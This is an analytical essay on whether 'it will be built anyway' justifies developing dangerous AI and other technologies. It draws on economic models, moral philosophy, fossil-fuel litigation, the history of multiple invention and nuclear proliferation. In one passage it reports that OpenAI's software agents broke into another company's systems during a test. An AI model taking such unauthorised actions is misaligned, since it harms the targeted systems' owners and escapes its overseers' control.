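# Waiting and Preparing When a Dangerous Capability Is Coming Anyway

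## What does "coming anyway" mean?

People who build a dangerous technology, and officials who allow it, often justify themselves by saying that it will exist soon whatever they do. This argument is old in debates over weapons, and since the early 2020s people have made it constantly about artificial intelligence. Judging it takes ethics, to decide whether it matters that someone else would have done the same, and economics, because even a capability that nobody can prevent may arrive earlier or later, and the world may or may not be ready for it. A capability here is something an actor becomes able to do, such as breaking a code or making a weapon, whether or not anyone ever does it.

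Suppose firm A can finish a dangerous capability in two years and firm B in three. A's lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, is one year. Suppose also that a defence against the capability takes four years to build and install. That is the preparation time, which runs from the decision to put a protection in place until the protection works. The counterfactual arrival date, when the capability would exist if A held back, is year three, because B would still finish it then.

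If work on the defence starts today, it will be ready in year four. The world is then exposed for two years if A goes ahead, and for one year even if A stops. To avoid that last year of exposure, somebody would have had to begin a year ago, when B was four years from finishing and the threat looked speculative. Many people would rather wait for proof, but the warning time, between convincing evidence of a threat and the harm itself, may be too short. If the first convincing evidence is a working prototype that appears six months before the finished version, nobody can build a four-year defence in time.

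The risk of harm from exposure depends on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which over a year produces a probability of about 11 percent. Over two years, the probability is about 21 percent. If this hazard applies while the capability exists and the defence does not, and A's restraint shortens that period from two years to one, it cuts the chance of disaster from 21 percent to 11. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. For a disaster that would cost $100 billion, the expected loss drops from roughly $21 billion to $11 billion, so A's year of restraint is worth about $10 billion, minus whatever good the capability would have done in that year.

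### The argument in four steps

Set against these figures, the usual justification runs like this:

1. The capability will arrive.
2. My restraint does not change that.
3. So my restraint achieves nothing.
4. So I may go ahead, or even should.

A's managers could sincerely assert the first two lines, since B will finish and A cannot stop B. The third line is false in the example, where A's restraint makes a difference of about $10 billion. The error is in the word "that". A's restraint doesn't change whether the capability arrives, but it does change when it arrives, which is what mattered.

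The last step also has a gap, because "may" and "should" need different support. If the result is the same whoever builds the capability, A perhaps has an excuse for building it, but no reason to. Showing that A *should* build it requires showing that things go worse if B builds it first. But then A's choice does make a difference, and line 3 is false. People who argue from "it makes no difference" to "so it had better be us" are therefore relying on two arguments that contradict each other.

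In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten the result or wait for others to bring it about. This is about as strong a version of the claim as anyone has made. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human labour. Legislators hear milder versions. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, whose 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She found that participants used stories about AI's past and future to cast some ways of governing it as infeasible or even anti-American.

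### What the phrase runs together

Most of the variants appear in a single paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 by Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier AI company Anthropic. He wrote that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", that if one company held back, its rivals would get there "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. One can believe any of these claims and reject the other two. The first covers all of humanity and sets no date. The second covers one company at a time and comes close to setting a date. The third is largely about who ends up holding the technology.

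Whether a capability is "coming anyway" depends on who is deciding whether to stop. Firm A can truthfully say that firm B will build the capability anyway, and B can say the same of A. But if only these two firms can build it, it won't arrive if both stop, so a government with authority over both can't use either firm's excuse. A's own excuse is also weak if stopping would make B more willing to stop or make a common rule easier to pass. Line 3 requires that the capability would arrive even if A and everyone its choice could influence stopped, which is a much stronger claim than that it would arrive if A alone stopped.

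Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, noticed that the word "we" often hides options that are open to someone else. If the United States would restrain its AI industry but fears that China would then race ahead, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk. It could propose that both countries slow down, and the United States would agree.

Even for a firm acting alone, "someone else will do it" may be only partly true. *More on Inevitability* (Nick R.J., 2025) quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objecting that the argument assumes "a kind of infinitely liquid market", in which another party always takes the place of one that leaves. Some industries are like that, but he thought that so few people and businesses make so much of the progress in AI that one of them stopping would slow it appreciably. The replacement share is how much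 of the gap rivals fill, and it can be anything from none to all. According to Fudan University, Anthropic judged in 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. That is very likely right, but it still means that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish something.

B's three years, which line 2 treats as a fact about B alone, may depend partly on A. Rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff and copy its products, so a leader that stops also stops helping them. In Gan's illustrative case, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's work, and needs twelve months, not six, to catch a leader that has halted. Gan chose those inputs for a scenario and did not measure them, but it is plausible that B would arrive later than year three if A stopped. The date can also shift because B changes its effort. In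 the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one laboratory shows slight restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large enough relative to the stake, and speed up if it is smaller.

Calling a capability "inevitable" also doesn't specify when it will arrive. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) points out that the word covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen, so people can slide from "some day" to "we might as well do it today". Everyone will die some day, but nobody treats that as a reason to die today. Borretti proposes writing "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that the speaker commits to a claim that can be checked. In the two-firm example, the capability is 3-inevitable if A stops, and 2-inevitable only if A continues.

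Without the number, no evidence can count against the claim. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and his co-authors, Drago gives the example of Roman concrete, which builders lost for most of two thousand years. Over a long enough period, its return confirms that useful technologies always come, but the people who lived in between never had it. Grace describes the same habit in how people think about delays, treating any delay that cannot last forever as "essentially zero time". Even some opponents of inevitability do this. The blogger natezsharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, wants humanity to hold off from building AI that matches people at everything, yet dismisses a pause that is not nearly universal as a minor delay, without asking how long it would be or what anyone could do with it.

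In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues concede that bans and barriers can delay a technology, and they end by inviting engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. But if engineers can make full automation arrive sooner, other people can make it arrive later. The call to hurry actually depends on a separate claim, that full automation would do far more good than harm. That claim, if true, is a reason to build the technology whether or not it is inevitable, and inevitability gives no reason to hurry if the claim is false.

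"Will arrive" may also mean "will certainly arrive" or only "will probably arrive". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides believers in transformative AI along this line. Strong believers, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the history of technology reveals a law that guarantees the outcome. Weak believers think it likely, provided that present trends continue and that it is possible at all. The weaker position is easier to defend but gives the argument less support. If B has a four-in-five chance of succeeding, A's restraint creates a one-in-five chance that nobody gets the capability, and the overall probability of disaster falls from 21 percent to about 9. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a transformative outcome creates pressure to get there first. To that extent, the belief itself makes the outcome more likely.

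The remaining question is who builds it. Anthropic's stated reason for existing, which Lawfare quotes, is that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier. This position is coherent but incompatible with line 3, because it implies that who builds the AI matters a great deal and that the outcome would be worse if the careful builder stopped. Even if powerful AI is coming regardless, the argument still depends on whether the careful builder really is more careful and whether its presence makes the others faster.

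Different people also get a capability at different times, so the single arrival date in the two-firm example is a useful simplification there but risky to rely on in practice. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous AI model. Withholding it delays only the people who have no other route to something similar. In the paper's baseline figures, which are again illustrative, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years and casual misusers might never find one. A foreign intelligence service can therefore get the capability anyway even if a lone criminal would not. Withholding the model may keep the capability from the criminal but delay defenders longer than it delays the intelligence service.

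Line 3 therefore holds only if the same capability is certain to arrive on the same date, and to be equally dangerous in the hands of those who hold it, whatever A does and whatever A's choice leads others to do. Few people who say a capability is "coming anyway" believe all of that. Amodei evidently did not, since the January essay that called substantial slowing untenable also proposed denying chips to autocracies so that democracies could use the years gained to build more carefully. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling outright for a slower pace. At the end of November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a training delay at his own company.

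### Delay and preparation

Delaying the building or release of the capability can shorten the exposed period, and so can preparing the world for its effects. The example of the two firms shows why it is a mistake to argue about delay and preparation as one package, as people often do. The table gives the length of the exposed period and, in brackets, the chance of disaster during it if the risk is 1 percent a month.

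| Work on the defence starts | A goes ahead | A stops |
|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 1 year (11%) | None (0%) |
| Today | 2 years (21%) | 1 year (11%) |
| On convincing evidence, six months before the capability arrives | 3.5 years (34%) | 3.5 years (34%) |

Starting the defence a year earlier does as much good as persuading A to stop, and it doesn't require consent from anyone at A or B. In the bottom row, where everyone waits for proof, A's restraint does not shorten the exposed period at all. Work on the defence starts only when there is proof, and the proof arrives with the capability, so delaying the capability delays the defence by the same amount. Putting the danger off for a year may be worth something in itself, but the protective value of the delay depends on somebody using the time to prepare.

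Advocates of slowing AI now tend to make this connection themselves. After OpenAI's software agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about pacing development to give society "enough time" to harden, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei explains his earlier opposition to a pause in the same terms. He writes that the question in 2023 was always what to do with the extra time, and that researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now thinks that a year or two spent on that research could greatly reduce the risk.

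The time gained can still be too short. Commey considers giving selected defenders early access to a dangerous model, and shows that they get an exclusive head start only if they finish installing protection before attackers find a substitute and before any public release. Nobody knows in advance when either side will finish. If the four-year defence takes four years on average, attackers need 1.05 years on average, and each side has a constant hazard of finishing, the defenders finish first about one time in five, even if the developer never publishes the model.

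The strictest believers in inevitability think the order in which technologies appear is also fixed, so they would deny that preparation can get ahead of a dangerous capability. Drago replies that nothing about computing requires tools for attack to come before tools for defence. If he is right, people can avoid the harm from a capability even when they can't avoid the capability itself. The remaining questions are how much a period of waiting is worth when rivals may use it to catch up, and when to start work on a defence that takes longer to prepare than the warning is likely to allow.

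## Does "someone else will do it" justify doing it?

If someone else really will do the same thing, at the same time and with the same results, does that make it all right to do it? Philosophers have mostly approached this question by imagining a scientist offered work on chemical weapons. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (republished in Polish in the journal *Etyka* in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) begins with this case. His scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover found this argument hard to rebut and alarming to accept, because it seems to excuse almost anyone, including a hired killer or police torturer whose job someone else would always take.

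The problem is worst for consequentialists, who judge an act by how the world goes as a result of it. Glover, who sided with them, distinguished "it makes little difference" from "it makes no difference" and mostly rejected the first as a justification. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bowl. The bandits feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for his fraction of it. This principle doesn't cover the scientist, because the weapons programme would lose nothing if he stayed away, while the villagers would have had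 more beans if one bandit had stayed at home.

Glover also didn't think it helps to ask "what if everyone did that?" A fair description of the act has to mention that a substitute is waiting, and if every scientist in that position took the job, the programmes would be no bigger than if they had all refused. He put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small shifts of this kind can lead to further ones, as when people abandon a currency because others have. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, he will have to lie all the time, and it is hard to keep that out of the rest of his life.

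These considerations usually favour refusing, but not always. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. He thought we should accept the "someone else will do it" argument in that case, though perhaps without advertising that we had. He therefore let the argument excuse taking the job, after a search for side effects. A strict consequentialist would go further and say the scientist has a duty to take the job if anything, even the family's income, makes the outcome better than refusing would.

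### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams had already attacked that last step in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*. In his example, a chemist named George has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research faster.

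The colleague uses two arguments that the two-firm example showed to be in conflict. If the rival is keener, George does make a difference by accepting, because he slows the work down. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, must then say George ought to take the job, but Williams thought this was the wrong answer.

Williams rejected "negative responsibility", the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that idea is right, George's duty depends on the other applicant's plans, and an eager enough rival can oblige a lifelong opponent of chemical weapons to work on them. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, because it asks him to treat the conviction he has built his life around as one satisfaction among many, which other people's projects can outweigh. His objection did not rely on side effects.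 He doubted that George's choice would influence anyone, and he argued that a utilitarian could not consistently give much weight to George's bad feelings about a choice the utilitarian considers right.

The appeal to integrity answers the claim that George must take the job because someone worse otherwise will. It is much weaker as an argument that taking the job is wrong. A rival chemist who doesn't object to the weapons has no such conviction to protect, so integrity gives no grounds for criticising that chemist. Williams also didn't think integrity should always prevail. In his other example, Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian who tells Jim to shoot is probably right. So there must be some amount of prevented harm at which George's objection should give way, but Williams offered no method for finding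 it.

Glover replied that people who keep their hands clean usually leave somebody else worse off. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull an old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks. He also suspected that we admire people who refuse and then wrongly infer that refusing was right. However, George has only the recruiter's word that the rival is keener.

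### Harm that several people do together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit started with good deeds, where "someone else will do it" is plainly a sound argument. A hundred miners are trapped, and any four people can save them by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other lives elsewhere. She should go, because the other four will save the miners. Parfit held that we have to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise to find out how much good or harm an act does.

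By that measure, oddly, if two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither has made him worse off. Parfit kept the measure but denied that it settles whether an act is wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the shooting, that group is both gunmen.

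The principle also applies to both firms in the two-firm example if both go on to build the capability, because they could have prevented the harm only if both had stopped. Neither firm can excuse itself by pointing to what the other did. The principle fits George's case less well, because only one chemist can hold the job, and if George takes it, his rival has done nothing.

Parfit did allow an exception. In another of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then kills the man painlessly, as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else. Y is not part of the group, because Y would not have acted if X had not used the poison. Firm A could claim the same exception only if it would have stopped had B stopped, and it would also need to show some good result, as Y could. This test is demanding, but one can at least check it by asking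 whether A will commit to stopping when B does. Parfit added that someone who has made the best choice given what others do may still have failed in a duty if he could have persuaded the group to do something better.

So for Parfit, "someone else will do it" removes one reason against the act, that it leaves somebody worse off than they would have been, but there is still a reason not to take part in a joint harm.

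Replacement is also rarely certain, and even a small chance of making a difference can matter a great deal. Parfit gave the example of a US presidential election in which one vote has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result. With two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit to each American, which may well exceed the trouble of voting. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applied the same reasoning to shopping. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. In general, if *n* people act and one of them triggers a total harm *H*, each act has an expected harm of *H*/*n*.

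Julia Nefsky published a reply the same year. In her summary of her position in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she says that some acts have no chance of making a difference and others have only a minuscule one. For the second point she relies on Mark Budolfson, who developed the objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). If waste and spare stock cut the customer's chance of triggering an order from 1 in 25 to 1 in 2,500, the expected effect falls to a hundredth of a chicken.

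The hardest cases for Kagan are those in which no single act has a noticeable effect. In one of his examples, a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine, and the victim cannot feel the difference that any one switch makes. Kagan thought that such cases must contain a threshold, and Nefsky thought he had dismissed the problem too quickly. She argues that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as many voters believe they do. On her view, people have a duty to do their part enough of the time, but this does not settle what they should do on any one occasion. The dispute matters a lot for shoppers and voters, but less when only a few actors can build something, because each of them supplies a large part of the total effort.

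Kagan's arithmetic also depends on nobody else eating the chicken the customer leaves behind. Someone might if the shop cuts the price to clear its shelves. When one person stops buying a good, other people buy part of what that person gave up, and economists have estimated how much for some goods.

### Measuring replacement in fossil fuels

In a market, the replacement share depends on how producers and buyers respond to the price. Suppose an oil company leaves 100 barrels a day in the ground. The price rises slightly, so other producers pump more and buyers use less, until the two responses together close the gap. If a 1 percent rise in price increases other producers' output by *s* percent and reduces consumption by *d* percent, then for a company that is small relative to the market:

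replacement share = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

With *s* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.3, the share is 0.4, so other producers supply 40 of the 100 barrels and nobody burns the remaining 60. The share is exactly one only if buyers ignore the price completely or other producers can expand without limit at the old price.

A published estimate for Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from the Canadian oil sands to refineries and ports in the United States, also implies a share of 0.4. President Obama had said he would approve the pipeline only if it did not "significantly exacerbate the problem of carbon pollution". Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, used a simple economic model to test that condition. Davis (2014) reports their finding that each extra barrel produced would lower the price of oil and so raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. The other 0.4 barrels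 would displace oil from elsewhere. Erickson told Climate Central that the State Department's analysis had left out this effect on prices.

If a pipeline is cancelled, the same Canadian oil might reach the market by another route, and other producers might replace some of the oil that doesn't. If a pipeline would carry 100,000 barrels a day and half of this oil would otherwise travel by rail, cancelling it keeps 50,000 barrels a day off the market. If other producers replace 20,000 of them, world consumption falls by 30,000, so the overall replacement share is 0.7. If all the oil would have gone by rail, cancelling the pipeline does nothing for the climate. This possibility is largely why the estimated effect on emissions ranged from zero to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Because that range includes zero, "it will happen anyway" could have been true of this particular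 pipeline. In their answer to critics, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) acknowledged deep uncertainty about how markets respond.

### In court

When the US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, it concluded that refusing them would not lower national carbon dioxide emissions, because other mines would supply the same coal. The leases would extend the life of two mines that produced almost 20 percent of US coal, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin in *Tenth Circuit Holds Bureau of Land Management Improperly Relied On Unsupported and Irrational Assumption*. Even if other mines had replaced 90 percent of that coal, refusing the leases would still have had a large effect, because the missing tenth would have been nearly 2 percent of the country's coal.

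Two environmental groups sued, lost in the district court and won on appeal (Justia, *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management*, 2017). The appeals court found that the bureau had no evidence for its claim, which Judge Briscoe called a "blanket assertion" that was "unsupported by hard data" (E&E News, *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review*). It also found that the bureau had used some government energy projections while ignoring others that contradicted the claim. Even with better data, the court would have rejected the assumption of perfect substitution as irrational, because it was "contrary to basic supply and demand" principles (E&E News, *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*). In the formula's terms, the bureau had assumed that taking a large source of coal off the market would leave the price, or at least consumption, unchanged.

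The statute requires agencies to take what the Tenth Circuit (2017) called a "hard look" at environmental consequences, and the court found that the bureau had failed to do so. It did not rule that the coal should stay in the ground. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in such cases, so a similar challenge might now be harder to win.

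An Australian court rejected a version of this argument in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). The company wanted to open a coal mine in New South Wales and argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy the same coal from new mines abroad. Chief Judge Preston found no certainty that those mines would open. He also held that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical other project might cause it too. That second point is a moral claim as well as a legal one, and it would hold even if the company had proved that the other mines would open. He refused consent for the mine, partly for reasons unrelated to the climate, such as its effect on the landscape and the local community.

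In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court cited estimates that each barrel of oil left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term. By these estimates, other producers replace 40% to 80% of the oil, so the claim that others will replace it is partly right, and may be mostly right.

The same question applies to a weapons laboratory or an AI company, but the answer is harder to estimate because a dangerous capability has no world price from which to work out *s* and *d*. It can also be copied, so a single rival that finishes a design may be able to supply everyone who wants it, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. The share therefore depends heavily on when it is measured. In the two-firm example, if A stops, B replaces none of the missing capability between year two and year three, and all of it afterwards.

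## How often do supposedly inevitable capabilities arrive?

The two-firm example assumes that firm B will finish. A real rival might give up, run out of money or never start, so the argument needs evidence that somebody else usually succeeds. People who believe in inevitability mostly cite inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1876, for instance, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed rival claims to the telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases and concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

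In 1961, after collecting 264 cases, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation, because all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without knowing about his. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Lemley, reports that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that independent teams arrived at almost all of them at nearly the same time, and that many of the exceptions came from accidents or experimental errors.

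### What the lists leave out

A list of double inventions shows that duplication happens, but not how often. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the people who compiled these lists did not survey all the discoveries that only one person made. They also could not have listed the discoveries that nobody made. Suppose there are 100 possible discoveries, each has one finder on average over some period, and who finds what is random. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of discoveries with exactly *k* finders is e⁻¹/*k*!. About 37 of the discoveries have no finder, 37 have one, and 26 have two or more. A historian could make an impressive list from the 26, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries did not arrive in that period.

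The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton thinks the real record looks much like this. In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018), he reports that pairs of discoverers far outnumber all larger groups combined, and that discoveries made once outnumber all the rest. He takes this as proof that chance matters more than the spirit of the times. Li, Lin and Wu disagree in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025). They examined 12,564 influential papers published between 1900 and 2020, looking for groups that had displaced the same earlier work, and also reanalysed Merton's and Simonton's lists. Every dataset had a long tail of discoveries with many finders, which the Poisson distribution does not predict, and they concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But we would also expect a long tail if some problems attracted far more researchers than others. Their data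 also cannot include breakthroughs that nobody made, a limitation the older lists share.

Merton saw part of this difficulty. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he noted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely by a given date. He warned that if funders paid for only one or two attempts, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. This warning applies especially to capabilities that only a handful of organisations can afford to build.

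Some of the supposed duplicates were not independent either. Chester Moore Hall invented a lens free of colour distortion in about 1728 and kept it secret. John Dollond, who patented the same idea thirty years later, had learned of Hall's lens indirectly. Thomas Hancock developed his process for hardening rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Many duplicates also came late. Simonton cites a study in which about a fifth of multiple discoveries happened within a single year, while more than a third took a decade or longer. Biologists took 35 years to rediscover Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. A gap that long matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to build a weapon now, even if it hardly matters to a sociologist who wants to know whether geniuses are replaceable.

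Clancy collected estimates of how often researchers independently work on the same thing. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, that implies a risk of about 2.5 percent per project. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. If someone drops an idea and the probability that someone else rediscovers and publishes it is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has published it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 to 3 percent a year, that chance is 54 to 67 percent after twenty years.

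So most ideas are not coming anyway, at least not soon. But most ideas don't matter much, and more people work on the important ones. In the protein data, the most popular target drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy supposes, for illustration, that an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, which leaves only a 12 percent chance that no one has rediscovered it after twenty years.

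Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* supports the idea that major inventions are different. Potter used a Wikipedia timeline to select about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found that 105 had more than one workable proposal or serious attempt, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. These counts could understate how often someone else would have made the invention, because rivals often stop when they hear that someone has beaten them. They could also overstate it, because Potter often had to guess whether two efforts were independent.

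A dangerous capability that everyone can see coming probably counts as one of the important ideas. At Clancy's rate of 10 percent a year, it is very likely to arrive within twenty years, but the chance that nobody else has it after six years is still slightly better than even.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more careful version of the claim, which doesn't rely on lists. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that neglected capabilities get easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture would be false, he notes, if some such capability were physically possible but too hard to develop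 with any amount of effort, or if it were feasible but people never developed it.

The conjecture is plausible, but it gives no date for a capability's arrival, so it can't show that restraint achieves nothing and does little to justify going ahead today. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions can make a capability arrive sooner. He also says that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

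A capability can also take a long time to arrive, even when the need is desperate. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This delay happened even though nobody was trying to hold penicillin back and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

### Nuclear weapons after 1945

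Nuclear weapons are a better test than scientific papers, because after August 1945 every government knew they worked and many wanted them. Eight states have openly tested one.

| State | First test | Years after the previous state |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 3 |
| France | February 1960 | 7 |
| China | October 1964 | 5 |
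| India | May 1974 | 10 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 24 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 8 |

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most analysts think it had one by the late 1960s. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Test dates are only a rough guide to when a state became able to build a weapon. Pakistan, for example, could probably have assembled one about a decade before its test.

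The Soviet test came much sooner than the Americans expected, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and spies were part of the reason. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Kurchatov decided to follow the Americans' route, according to The New York Review of Books. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a 1950 newspaper report. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that Fuchs and other spies together saved it about two years.

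If those estimates are right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without help from spies, and the American lead would have been five or six years instead of four. Besides information, Kurchatov needed uranium, which came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and eventually Soviet Central Asia, where prisoners dug it out.

"They will get it anyway", then, proved true of the strongest rival within a few years but false of most other countries, although well-informed people expected otherwise. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes President Kennedy as saying in March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He later mentioned 25 as a possibility for the 1970s. There were seven by the end of 1975, counting Israel, and half a century later there are only nine.

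Kennedy's forecast is hard to score because he was describing a danger he wanted to prevent. His government signed a treaty that August banning all but underground nuclear tests, and in 1968 the nuclear powers began signing up other states to a treaty against the spread of the weapons. Many countries that did not build nuclear weapons also had an American promise of protection. Sweden gave up its weapons programme, and West Germany and Japan never built a bomb although they had the industry to do so. These countries either had the capability or could have acquired it quickly, so their restraint is evidence about what governments choose to build, but much weaker evidence that the capability failed to spread.

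The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned whether a capability is permanent once obtained. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that designing a bomb depends on judgement that experts acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Even states with a great deal of information about the American bomb had to work much of it out again for themselves. If the existing designers retired without training successors, MacKenzie and Spinardi thought, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent them. They would still know that a bomb is possible and roughly how one works, so they would probably need less time than the first inventors did. If this is right, a lost capability could be recovered, but it would take years. The argument applies far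 less to something people can copy outright, such as the files of an open-weight AI model.

### When countries held back

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging case for hopes that restraint will spread. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

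Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union would make germ weapons anyway was right, but that doesn't mean the United States lost much by stopping. American germ weapons could not have protected Americans from Soviet ones, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. natezsharpe similarly thinks the treaty was relatively easy to accept because countries had more effective weapons and no company stood to profit from germ weapons. The treaty also had no provision for inspections, so the Soviet case is a strong argument against trusting promises that nobody can check. It is weaker evidence that restraint makes a rival do more, since the Soviet Union might have expanded its programme whatever Nixon did.

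On the other side, Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has compiled examples of technologies that people held back for decades out of concern for safety or ethics. She guesses they had substantial economic value. If she is right, the examples show that people can resist strong incentives. Holding back a technology worth little would not show this.

One of her examples is the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. A working vaccine would have been enormously valuable to patients, but companies may not have given up much profit. Most deaths occur in poor countries, whose governments could not pay high prices. Fifteen years after the ban ended, no company had brought a vaccine to market.

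Grace suggests that countries could have made themselves more competitive by cloning or genetically altering people, yet hardly any tried. But a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, so a government would wait two decades or more for an uncertain return. The ability to alter people's genes already existed when a scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, and the authorities restricted its use by imprisoning him.

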